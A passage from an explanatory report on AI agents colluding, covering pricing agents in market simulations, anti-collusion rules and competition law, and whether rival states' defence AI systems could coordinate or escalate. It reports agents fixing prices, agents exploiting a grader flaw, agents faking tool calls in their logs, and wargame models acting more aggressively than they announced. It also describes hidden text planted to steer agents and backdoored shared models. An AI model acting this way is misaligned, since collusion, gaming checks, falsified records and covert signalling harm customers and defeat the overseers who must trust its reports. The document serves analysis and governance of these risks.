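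A company can wipe its own agent's memory but not its competitor's. In a market, high prices also remain profitable after a reset, and the new agent can often look up the old prices. I expect a reset to delay tacit collusion rather than end it, but this is untested. Cahyono tried two market simulations but abandoned them because new agents didn't start out competing, so he couldn't tell lasting collusion from their normal behaviour.

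### Written rules and enforced rules

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest measure. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this instruction with having no rules and with rules that carried penalties.

In the simulated market, two firms each make two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The firms choose how much of each to make, and a product's price falls as the total amount rises. By the market's formula, a competing firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Firms collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product mostly to the other firm.

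The researchers scored each run from 0, for no sign of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion. The score depended on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome. They tested three pairs of agents running on the same model and three pairs on models from different developers, and ran each pair 15 times under each set of rules.

| 90 runs in each column | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
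|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

To enforce the rules, a simple program monitored the firms' output. It checked for firms changing output together, output that stayed suspiciously similar, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising too much. If it found enough evidence, a second program looked up the penalty in a published rulebook.

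A firm first got a warning, then fines that rose from 35 to 75 and finally 100 per cent of a round's profit. As a last resort, it had to stop producing for a few rounds. Firms that moved back towards competition could earn credits to reduce their fines. In every round, the agents saw their current status and advice on how to recover, but the system never changed their decisions.

The penalties work if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. For example, if colluding earns an extra 6 a round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to be at least 24. In practice, the threat alone wasn't enough, and the system had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

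The large fall in the collusion score is good evidence that agents respond to penalties, but weaker evidence that customers benefit. The researchers scored collusion with much the same measurements that triggered the fines, so the agents may have learned to avoid the patterns being measured without competing harder on price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. Profits were 16 per cent lower than with no rules, but the fines account for some of that difference.

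Fining firms for specialising too much could also discourage efficient behaviour, because each firm makes one product more cheaply and some specialisation saves money. A marketplace that adopted such rules would have to decide how much specialisation is normal.

The written ban had inconsistent effects. It lowered the average score from 3.2 to 2.4 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Yet GPT-5 Mini cut its prices almost to cost when Keppo and colleagues told it not to collude, so an operator can't assume that an instruction that worked in one market will work in another.

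Buying agents from different developers gave no protection against collusion in this market. Without rules, the mixed pairs had an average score of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs running on the same model. In some of the earlier experiments, however, differences between agents did lower prices.

A seller can ban collusion in its own agent's instructions, but it can't fine a competitor whose agent colludes. Fines would have to come from someone with authority over both sellers, such as the owner of an online marketplace. That owner might not want to impose them, since it may take a percentage of every sale and earn more when prices are high.

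### Agents that report others

Cartel members have a reason to report each other if the first to confess escapes punishment. MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros this way when it revealed a European cartel of truck makers. Idowu and colleagues propose similar rewards for AI agents, with smaller rewards for agents that report later.

The threat of retaliation might still deter an agent. A 2023 proposal by Banerjee would compensate the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliated by cutting theirs. In theory, every seller would then try to cut its price first, so nobody would need compensation. But agents might make false reports about competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Agents that drifted into high prices may also not recognise that they have anything to confess.

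The best evidence that agents will report each other comes from a Google DeepMind experiment. Clark reports that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro were told to solve 71 mathematical problems without cheating. They could post on a public board, send private messages and see successful solutions in a shared library. After they had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit it spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

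Nine per cent of the agents used the trick readily, 5 per cent gave in after hesitating, 24 per cent refused and objected, and 62 per cent never noticed. Well over half of the agents that knew about the cheating therefore opposed it. They warned others, filed complaints and suggested repairs, and one stopped work in protest. Some of the agents that cheated also reported the flaw, much as a cartel member might confess.

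None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the complaints during the experiment, and the agents couldn't remove false solutions or formally challenge them. As The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out, the researchers set out to study collaboration, not cheating, so this is one unplanned case. The honest agents were also losing problems to the cheats, which gave them a reason to complain that a partner in successful price-fixing wouldn't have.

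In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated much less often when they saw a warning from an honest agent. With one cheating agent on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the team's record had marked a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted.

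An operator can give its own agents a way to report suspected collusion and have someone read the reports. The operator will spend time on false reports, and its agents will spend some time watching each other. But a seller that profits from high prices might prefer an agent that doesn't report collusion.

### Identity and records

Penalties and rewards are of little use if nobody can tell which agent earned them. One proposal is to give each agent a cryptographic key to sign its messages and actions. Others can check the signature but can't forge it without the key. The signature identifies whoever controls the key, but not the model behind it, so an operator could still replace Model A with Model A.1 under the same key. Idowu and colleagues note that no globally accepted standard defines when an altered model counts as a new one.

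It would be simpler to tie the key to the operator and record violations under that key. The operator would then keep its history when it changed models. This is in tension with changing pseudonyms, but a marketplace could know which operator each agent belongs to while hiding this from the other agents.

Operators need to keep logs where agents can't alter them. Luo and colleagues mention that agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own transcripts. An operator can prevent this by having the tools sign their results, or by keeping an *append-only* log, where new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept such a log of every penalty, with a digital fingerprint of the rulebook. Any change to the rules would change the fingerprint, so a firm could check which version it had been penalized under.

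An operator can keep these records for its own agents without anyone's consent. Competitors are unlikely to share their records with each other, but an independent auditor or a marketplace could compare them without showing either company the other's records. Both companies would have to agree to this, unless the marketplace made it a condition of selling there.

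## What competition law can do

Competition law applies to every seller in a country, while a marketplace can set rules only for its own site and may not want to. Authorities can also make companies hand over confidential records. But the law mostly punishes companies for agreeing to act together, and AI agents may be able to keep prices high without any agreement.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

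In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The European Union and the United Kingdom also prohibit *concerted practices*, in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement, for example by telling each other what they plan to charge.

In Goodwin's podcast *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, the antitrust lawyer Arman Oruc explains the American rule using petrol stations as an example. An owner who sees the station across the street charging $5.50 a gallon may legally match that price, and so may a third station down the road. But an owner who shouts across to ask whether the other will stick to $5.50 has broken the law.

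Drivers pay $5.50 whether stations agree on the price or silently match it, but there are reasons to allow the matching. Sellers have to watch each other's prices to compete, and a court could hardly order a station to set its price as though it couldn't see the sign across the street. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing*, an American case based on matching prices also needs either an agreement or "plus factors", which are signs that the companies coordinated. One plus factor is a price rise that would lose money unless competitors followed.

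Much of the law on AI agents is untested, but the likely positions are as follows.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators tell their agents to collude | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Agents agree by message | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
| Competitors share one pricing tool | Depends on the data and on who decides the price; some states have extra rules | Probably illegal if the tool passes on private information | Can be illegal if the tool passes on private information |
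| Agents reach high prices independently | Lawful without further evidence | Lawful | Lawful, but the CMA may still be able to intervene |

### When operators or their agents agree

The first case is easy for competition law, because the two poster sellers on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and their software only carried out the agreement. An operator whose AI agent was instructed never to undercut a particular competitor would be in the same position. In the UK, a company can be fined up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, and the people involved can be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime.

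The second case is harder because the operators may know nothing about the deal. Suppose two shops each tell an agent to maximise profit, and the agents exchange messages and settle on a price of ten dollars, much as Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do in the vending-machine simulation. Oruc describes collusion as a "meeting of the minds" and says that intent matters, so an American defendant could argue that no person had agreed to anything. That argument would probably fail, because American companies can already be liable for price-fixing by employees who broke company rules, and an agent with the power to set prices does much the same job as an employee.

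The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, quoted in *Agentic AI* by Prompers, Ford and colleagues, compare an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a firm's direction. The algorithm "remains under the firm's control", so the firm is liable for what it does. A compliance programme may help to show that the firm took care, but Prompers and colleagues warn that neither the Commission nor the UK's Competition and Markets Authority will generally reduce a fine because of one.

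Proving an agreement would be difficult if investigators couldn't read the AI agents' messages. Adevărul's *Cum poate inteligența artificială să mențină prețurile ridicate* summarises an article by two Romanian lawyers on this problem. Contact between the agents doesn't prove an illegal agreement, though even a single exchange could matter if it influenced later prices. Investigators could compare the timing of the messages with that of the price changes. They could also cut the connection and see whether prices fall, although a fall might have other causes.

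Agents could also receive instructions from a competitor without any conversation. Prompers and colleagues describe competitors hiding text in documents they publish regularly, so that each other's agents raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. The text could be white on a white background, which a person might not notice but an agent would read. If the competitors do this knowingly, the usual law on collusion applies. If only one does it, there may be no agreement, because the other company's agent was tricked.

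### When competitors share a pricing tool

Lawyers call the third case *hub-and-spoke* collusion. The competitors are the spokes, and they coordinate through a hub, such as a software supplier, without dealing with each other directly.

The best-known competition case over pricing software is against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and received recommendations based on one another's data. The department later added several large landlords to the case.

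RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the aim as keeping competitors' sensitive information out of the software's rent-setting and ending practices that aligned landlords' prices. The main terms appear in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*:

- The software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
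- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

Fortune (2025) reports that RealPage settled without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. A judge approved the settlement in 2026, though WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's own case against the company continued. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 homes, settled with the Justice Department and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. The court entered a final consent judgment against another landlord, LivCor, in July 2026.

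These settlements bind only the parties and don't establish that the software was illegal, though other cases could. Koenig (2026) reports in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* that in May 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey allowed the state's claims against RealPage and most of the landlords to proceed, because the state alleged that all but one of the landlords had largely handed over their pricing decisions. In the District of Columbia, a judge cancelled a trial date set for March 2027.

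American courts disagree about how to treat shared pricing tools. They treat some claims as price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects, and for others they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, a summary of an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss, says that plaintiffs generally do better if competitors pooled confidential data and received specific price recommendations, and worse if the tool used public information or only a company's own data.

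In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they may be breaking the law if they could reasonably expect a tool's recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told them that it does. The tool's supplier can also be liable.

The distinction between private and public data leaves a large gap in how competition law covers AI agents. In most of the pricing experiments, agents kept prices high by reading prices that a real shop would publish anyway. Two shops wouldn't form a hub-and-spoke arrangement just because their agents run on the same model. The case against them would be much stronger if the model's developer passed one shop's plans to the other.

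### State laws aimed at pricing software

California has tried to make such cases easier to bring. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The act prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price.

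The definition makes no exception for public data, so it could cover a language model that two shops use to set prices based on each other's websites. But using a common pricing algorithm isn't illegal by itself. Someone still has to show a conspiracy or coercion, and the law doesn't define coercion.

The more important change for AI agents may be a procedural one: a plaintiff only has to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and doesn't have to rule out that the companies acted independently. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* says that legislators wanted more cases to reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. If two agents had agreed by message, customers might obtain the logs through discovery. Brumfield (2026), in *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion*, thinks the change matters less, because most California courts already applied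 a similar standard.

Drivers have sued Kalibrate, a supplier of fuel-pricing software, and the owners of more than 1,700 California petrol stations under competition law. According to Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*, the drivers allege that stations using the software charge 6 to 30 cents more per gallon. They also allege that the software lets stations start or join a "restoration", in which nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices sharply at about the same time. If the software works as alleged, it is easier to challenge in court than two agents that merely watch each other, because competitors can use it to join a price rise.

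New York went further for housing with a law that, since December 2025, has prohibited landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage challenged the ban, and on 29 September 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it.

The court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects. It found that the ban probably restricted more speech than necessary, because the ban did not distinguish between public and private data. The court read the law as preventing a landlord from hiring a consultant to collect publicly available rents and recommend a price. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) notes that the court called its decision a "close call".

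The ruling is preliminary, and the attorney general asked the court in October to reconsider it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs can still sue under the ban. The court also left in place a separate rule against helping landlords agree not to compete. A New Jersey law that takes effect in July 2027 prohibits software suppliers from facilitating either agreements or "parallel pricing" among landlords. That comes closer to covering tacit collusion, but only in housing and only when landlords use the same supplier.

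### When agents reach high prices independently

In the fourth case, nobody has agreed to anything. Each shop chose its own agent, used public prices and told the agent to make money. Under current law, the shops would probably escape punishment in all three places, even if customers paid the full monopoly price.

The CMA can also carry out a *market investigation*, which looks at whether a market works well and can lead to remedies even if no company has broken the law. The CMA says it may be able to deal with coordination this way without establishing that the businesses reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. It could perhaps order sellers to limit what their agents see of competitors' prices, a restriction that lowered prices in some simulations. But a market investigation doesn't punish sellers for what they earned beforehand, so it does little to deter them.

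### How a fine changes the incentives

Fines deter collusion by making it less profitable than undercutting. In the earlier example of repeated dealing, a seller earned 10 a month by colluding, or 18 in the first month and 4 a month afterwards by undercutting. High prices could last if the discount factor, δ, was at least about 0.57.

Now suppose that colluding sellers have a 10 per cent chance each month of a fine of 30, and that a seller which undercuts pays no fine. The expected fine is 3 a month, so colluding is worth 7 a month instead of 10. Keeping the high price pays only if

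7/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to 7 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so δ must be at least 11/14, or about 0.79. The calculation assumes that the sellers resume colluding after each fine. If a fine ends the collusion permanently, the threshold is about 0.87.

The assumption that an undercutting seller pays no fine is lenient, because a company that breaks a cartel agreement has still made one. If it faced the same risk of a fine in the month it undercut, undercutting would bring in 15 instead of 18, and the threshold would be only about 0.73. A fine is therefore more effective at breaking up a cartel if companies that leave get some protection from it.

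A 10 per cent monthly chance of being fined is also optimistic, since it means a 72 per cent chance of at least one fine within a year. At that rate, a fine of 60 would remove the whole gain from colluding, however patient the sellers are. At 1 per cent a month, the fine would have to be 600, which is five years of a colluding seller's profits. If the monthly profit of 10 comes from sales of 50, annual turnover is 600, and the UK maximum fine of 10 per cent of turnover is 60, a tenth of the fine needed. Damages claims from customers would add to the cost of colluding.

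If the agents reach high prices independently, there is no fine to expect, and the threshold stays at 0.57.

An agent may also ignore a fine that its operator would care about. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents saw their penalties every round. A legal fine may arrive years later, and an agent that pursues this month's profit won't account for it unless its operator tells it to.

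### Confessing for a piece of software

*Leniency* rules, which saved MAN from its fine for the truck cartel, can make each cartel member afraid that another will confess first. Suppose a confession by one seller leads to a fine of 30 for the other. If a seller thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other will confess this month, it expects to lose 7.5 by staying silent, more than the extra 6 it earns that month by colluding.

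The CMA has extended its leniency policy to companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also offers up to £250,000 to anyone who tells it about an illegal cartel, including an algorithmic one. An employee who finds a price-fixing deal in an agent's logs might therefore have a good reason to report it.

But leniency can't prompt operators to confess if they don't know that their agents made a deal. An operator that finds the deal in its logs has a strong reason to confess before the other operator does, and the logs would be much better evidence than a manager's memory of a meeting. The risk that either operator might expose the deal could also make the agents less willing to rely on each other. However, an operator that expects only trouble from its logs may prefer not to read them.

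Leniency doesn't help with prices that the agents reached independently, because a seller has no reason to seek protection for lawful conduct.

### Too little or too much

Critics argue that current law punishes the method of collusion and ignores the result. A California Assembly committee wrote that algorithmic price-fixing can be more efficient than traditional price-fixing and is harder to detect and prove. An earlier draft of AB 325 would have covered some companies that should have known what a pricing algorithm was doing, even if they did not. Legislators also dropped a plan to ban pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, which Morgan Lewis (2025) interprets as a sign that they feared discouraging innovation.

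The opposing worry is that a company can't take precautions against conduct it can't foresee. If every high price brought a fine, a seller might be punished because a competitor's agent raised prices first or demand suddenly rose. Some sellers would stop using agents that save money and sometimes lower prices. The CMA suggests instructing agents not to collude as one precaution, but this instruction had the opposite effect on some agents in the simulations, so a seller could follow the advice in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

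The OECD recommends asking whether a company could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did. Under this test, a shop might have a good defence if its agent escaped its restrictions and found a hidden channel to a competitor, but it would not if it had given the agent email access to competitors and never read the messages. Some researchers cited in the OECD paper would give authorities the right to audit the system or demand documentation, rather than create new prohibitions.

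Courts can use the test to decide who is responsible for illegal conduct, but not to make lawful conduct illegal. The pricing experiments have arguably made high prices foreseeable for some set-ups, yet a seller that foresees them and does nothing has not agreed with anyone. To reach that seller, legislators would have to prohibit something other than an agreement. With a rule about set-ups, such as a limit on how much of a competitor's price history an agent may use, companies would at least know in advance what they have to do. After the New York ruling, an American version would also need good evidence that the restriction lowers prices, and most of that evidence still comes from simulations.

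## Whether rival states' defence systems could coordinate

Competition authorities can fine companies and demand their logs, but no authority stands above two hostile states, so they have to prevent collusion themselves.

Real defence systems would meet some of the conditions that made the coalition in *Colossus* possible. Each would have information about the other, since a system that watches for an attack needs data on the enemy's capabilities. But armed forces isolate their most sensitive networks, so the systems would have trouble finding a way to communicate. Their instructions would conflict, so any shared interest would have to come from goals that neither government intended. They couldn't inspect each other's code, and a nuclear crisis may happen only once, so they would have little reason to rely on each other. Officers could also refuse a machine's recommendations, as long as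 governments leave that decision to them.

The story runs together three dangers that call for different safeguards:

- Secrets leak through a connection between the systems.
- The systems escalate against each other by accident.
- The systems cooperate against both governments.

Spies have stolen secrets through computer networks for decades, and researchers have studied escalation in simulated crises. The evidence about whether rival states' defence systems could cooperate against both governments is much more indirect. The attack on Hugging Face involved one company's agents, and Claude offered to fix prices in a simulated business. Proof of a military case would probably be in the two states' classified logs, so a lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

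### Secrets leaking through a connection

The simplest protection is an *isolated* network, which has no link to the internet or to any less secret network. Attackers then have to get a person or a device inside, and they sometimes succeed. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached the controls of Iranian centrifuges that weren't connected to the internet, probably on USB sticks. Complete isolation is also impractical for a defence system, which is useless without fresh radar data.

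A *one-way link*, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Software can't make data flow backwards, because the hardware to send it isn't there. An inward link can carry radar data into a secret system without letting anything out by the same route, though false data can still get in. Nobody can use an outward link to feed the system false data, but secrets can escape through it. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it usually sends everything more than once.

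A *controlled gateway* allows traffic in both directions but checks it. It might accept only messages in a fixed format and hold each one until a person approves it. It is less secure than a one-way link because its software can have faults. OpenAI's agents found a fault of this kind when they used a tool for reading the internet to post on a German wiki.

If two governments linked their defence systems, secrets could leak even if the systems didn't collude. Each side's intelligence services would try to exploit the link, for example by hiding instructions in a harmless-looking message. The leaders in *Colossus* cut the link because they fear losing their secrets, which is probably the most realistic fear in the film.

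Isolation also can't stop the systems from watching each other, because they are built to monitor the other side. The movements of aircraft and ships could then serve as signals, as prices do between competing shops. If one side's system recommends keeping patrols away from a border and the other side's does the same in response, the two have coordinated without exchanging messages. Both governments might welcome this. It would become collusion if the systems used the same signals to pursue something their governments didn't want. However, movements that human officers have to order are a slow and ambiguous way to communicate.

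### Escalation by accident

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. They moved simultaneously and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was a small chance that the computer would replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told this was an accident.

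| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lower step it had chosen, although some of the paper's footnotes describe these as choices. Gemini reached it once, by choice. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, but a military that tested such a model only in open-ended crises could badly misjudge it.

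Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves. The models sometimes reduced their aggression, but in all 21 games no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the accidents made things worse in a way that matters for real crises. The opponent saw only the move, not that it had gone further than intended. The model that made the move sometimes exploited the accident, reasoning that the opponent would now think it reckless.

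These results don't show whether rival systems would make or keep deals. The models' announcements weren't promises made in exchange for something, and the game had a winner and a loser, so the two players had little to gain by working together. Payne found that the models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. Claude matched its announcements in 84 per cent of cases at low stakes. At higher levels of escalation, 60 to 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, a pattern that would make a system a poor coalition partner.

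Payne's models were also playing leaders with set personalities, one of them risk-tolerant, and may have drawn on decades of Cold War fiction. Earlier studies had similar results, including the 2024 simulation of eight countries by Rivera and colleagues. By Payne's account, Lamparth and colleagues found in the same year that models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. These studies are reasonable evidence that language models would make dangerous commanders, but much weaker evidence about real defence systems, which may not use language models at all and usually leave such decisions to people.

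### When both sides use the same model

The two sides' systems might be more alike than their governments realise. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to China's army had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published. They designed it to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use. Within days, the company announced it was making Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors.

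This shows that a developer can't keep an openly available model out of a rival army, so two adversaries could end up with closely related versions of the same model without any contact. It doesn't show that either military gave Llama control of anything important, and that version is tiny by current standards.

Copies of a model could in theory cooperate without communicating, but Payne's games between copies give little sign of this. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. The Gemini game reached nuclear use on turn 1, while the two copies of GPT-5.2 were more restrained and played for 40 turns. There was only one game of each kind, and copies with a reason to cooperate might behave differently. But Anthropic's agents with incompatible instructions, which were also copies, began by sabotaging one another too.

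Other experiments cast doubt on whether loyalty would lead the systems to cooperate. Models protected a peer less when it had a bad record with them, and an enemy's system would have a very bad one. The strongest argument for expecting cooperation is still Yudkowsky's, but it concerns much more capable AIs with goals of their own, so experiments on present-day systems can't really test it.

Shared mistakes seem a more immediate danger than deliberate collusion. Suppose each side's warning system raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the errors are independent, both systems will raise one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If both run on the same model and the same events always trigger false alarms in both, this will happen about once in three years. Each side would then see the other preparing for war and take this as confirmation of its own alarm.

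Someone could also tamper with a common model before its publication, training it to behave differently when it encounters a certain phrase. Both militaries might copy that behaviour along with the weights, and their systems could then act together without having agreed on anything. A state can reduce these risks by using models from different developers for important jobs and comparing their answers, much as Drexler proposes.

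### What governments have promised

The main cause of harm in *Colossus* was that nobody could stop the machines. Keeping people in control removes that cause, and several governments have promised this for some decisions.

| Commitment | What people have to control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The use of force by autonomous weapons | Internal military rule |
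| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint political statement |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications | Non-binding resolution |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Major military operations | Spoken agreement, by the American account |

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Congress was stricter about nuclear weapons. Its defence act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision about using them.

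In a one-sentence statement, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). China's official summary included the same point, Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

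The sentence covers a leader's decision but not the information behind it. In *AI 2027*, the two AIs gain power mainly by giving their own governments alarming advice, while people still make the formal decisions. A president with ten minutes to respond and only an AI summary to read is in control only in a limited sense. France and Britain have promised more, with a policy of keeping people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

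*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes both formulas. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems won't initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own.

The nuclear-armed states, whose support matters most, all opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents, but not China, so China must have abstained. The United States seems to object more to international rules than to human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions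 on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation warning that a related resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" for AI.

Donald Trump and Xi appear to have widened the 2024 commitment to include conventional attacks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

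However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In Xinhua's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. Until the US and China put their agreement in writing, it will be hard to say what counts as a major operation or as involvement.

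### The channel for AI incidents

The White House announced on 25 September 2026, after a summit, that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The channel would connect officials rather than AI systems, unlike the link in *Colossus*.

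The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify a warning or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described the channel as a way to send direct alerts about serious incidents. He also said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing AI models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

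In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would still have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and find technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

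Such a channel would be most useful for preventing accidental escalation. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation.

It could also help to expose collusion. Suppose that officials in Beijing find strange messages from an American system in their defence network. From their side alone, they might not be able to tell an American hacking operation from a bargain between the two AIs. They could send Washington a digital fingerprint of a message, a short code calculated from its text. If Washington found a message with the same fingerprint in its system's logs and no record that anyone had ordered it, both governments would know they had a problem. Neither would have to hand over its logs, but Beijing would have to admit that something had got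 into its network. Neither government has proposed this use.

### What an agreement would have to verify

In one respect, an agreement to keep defence systems from coordinating would be easier to enforce than most arms control. A state gains an advantage by secretly building extra missiles, but it gains nothing by letting its AI conspire with the enemy's. Each government would therefore want to search its own networks, without the other side having to inspect them, for hidden links. However, a government may fail to notice what its own system is doing.

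An agreement on human control is different, because a state could gain by breaking it. Removing the officer who has to approve an attack might save several minutes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. An inspector might confirm that an officer has to approve an attack, but not that the officer would think before approving it. Even if inspectors could examine the software, its owner could change it after they left.

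Hostile states might want a link between their defence systems because an adversary that misunderstands an accident may start a war, which is also why Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Phone calls between officials may be too slow, because machines can react to each other within seconds. If the two sides wanted such a link, they would have to verify that it carried only what they had agreed.

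A link that carries little data leaves the systems little room to conspire. Suppose a gateway lets each system send one of 16 standard messages a day, such as "missile test today" or "that launch was an accident". Each message conveys 4 *bits*, or four yes-or-no answers. That adds up to 1,460 bits a year, enough for about 180 letters of ordinary text.

A system can also hide information in the time it sends a message. Choosing among the 86,400 seconds of a day adds about 16 bits to each message. If the gateway holds messages until the next full minute, the choice of time adds only about 10 bits, and a warning is delayed by less than a minute. Each side could run its own gateway and keep signed copies of every message, so neither could later deny what it had sent. These limits would stop two systems from exchanging detailed plans, but not from sending a signal whose meaning both already know.

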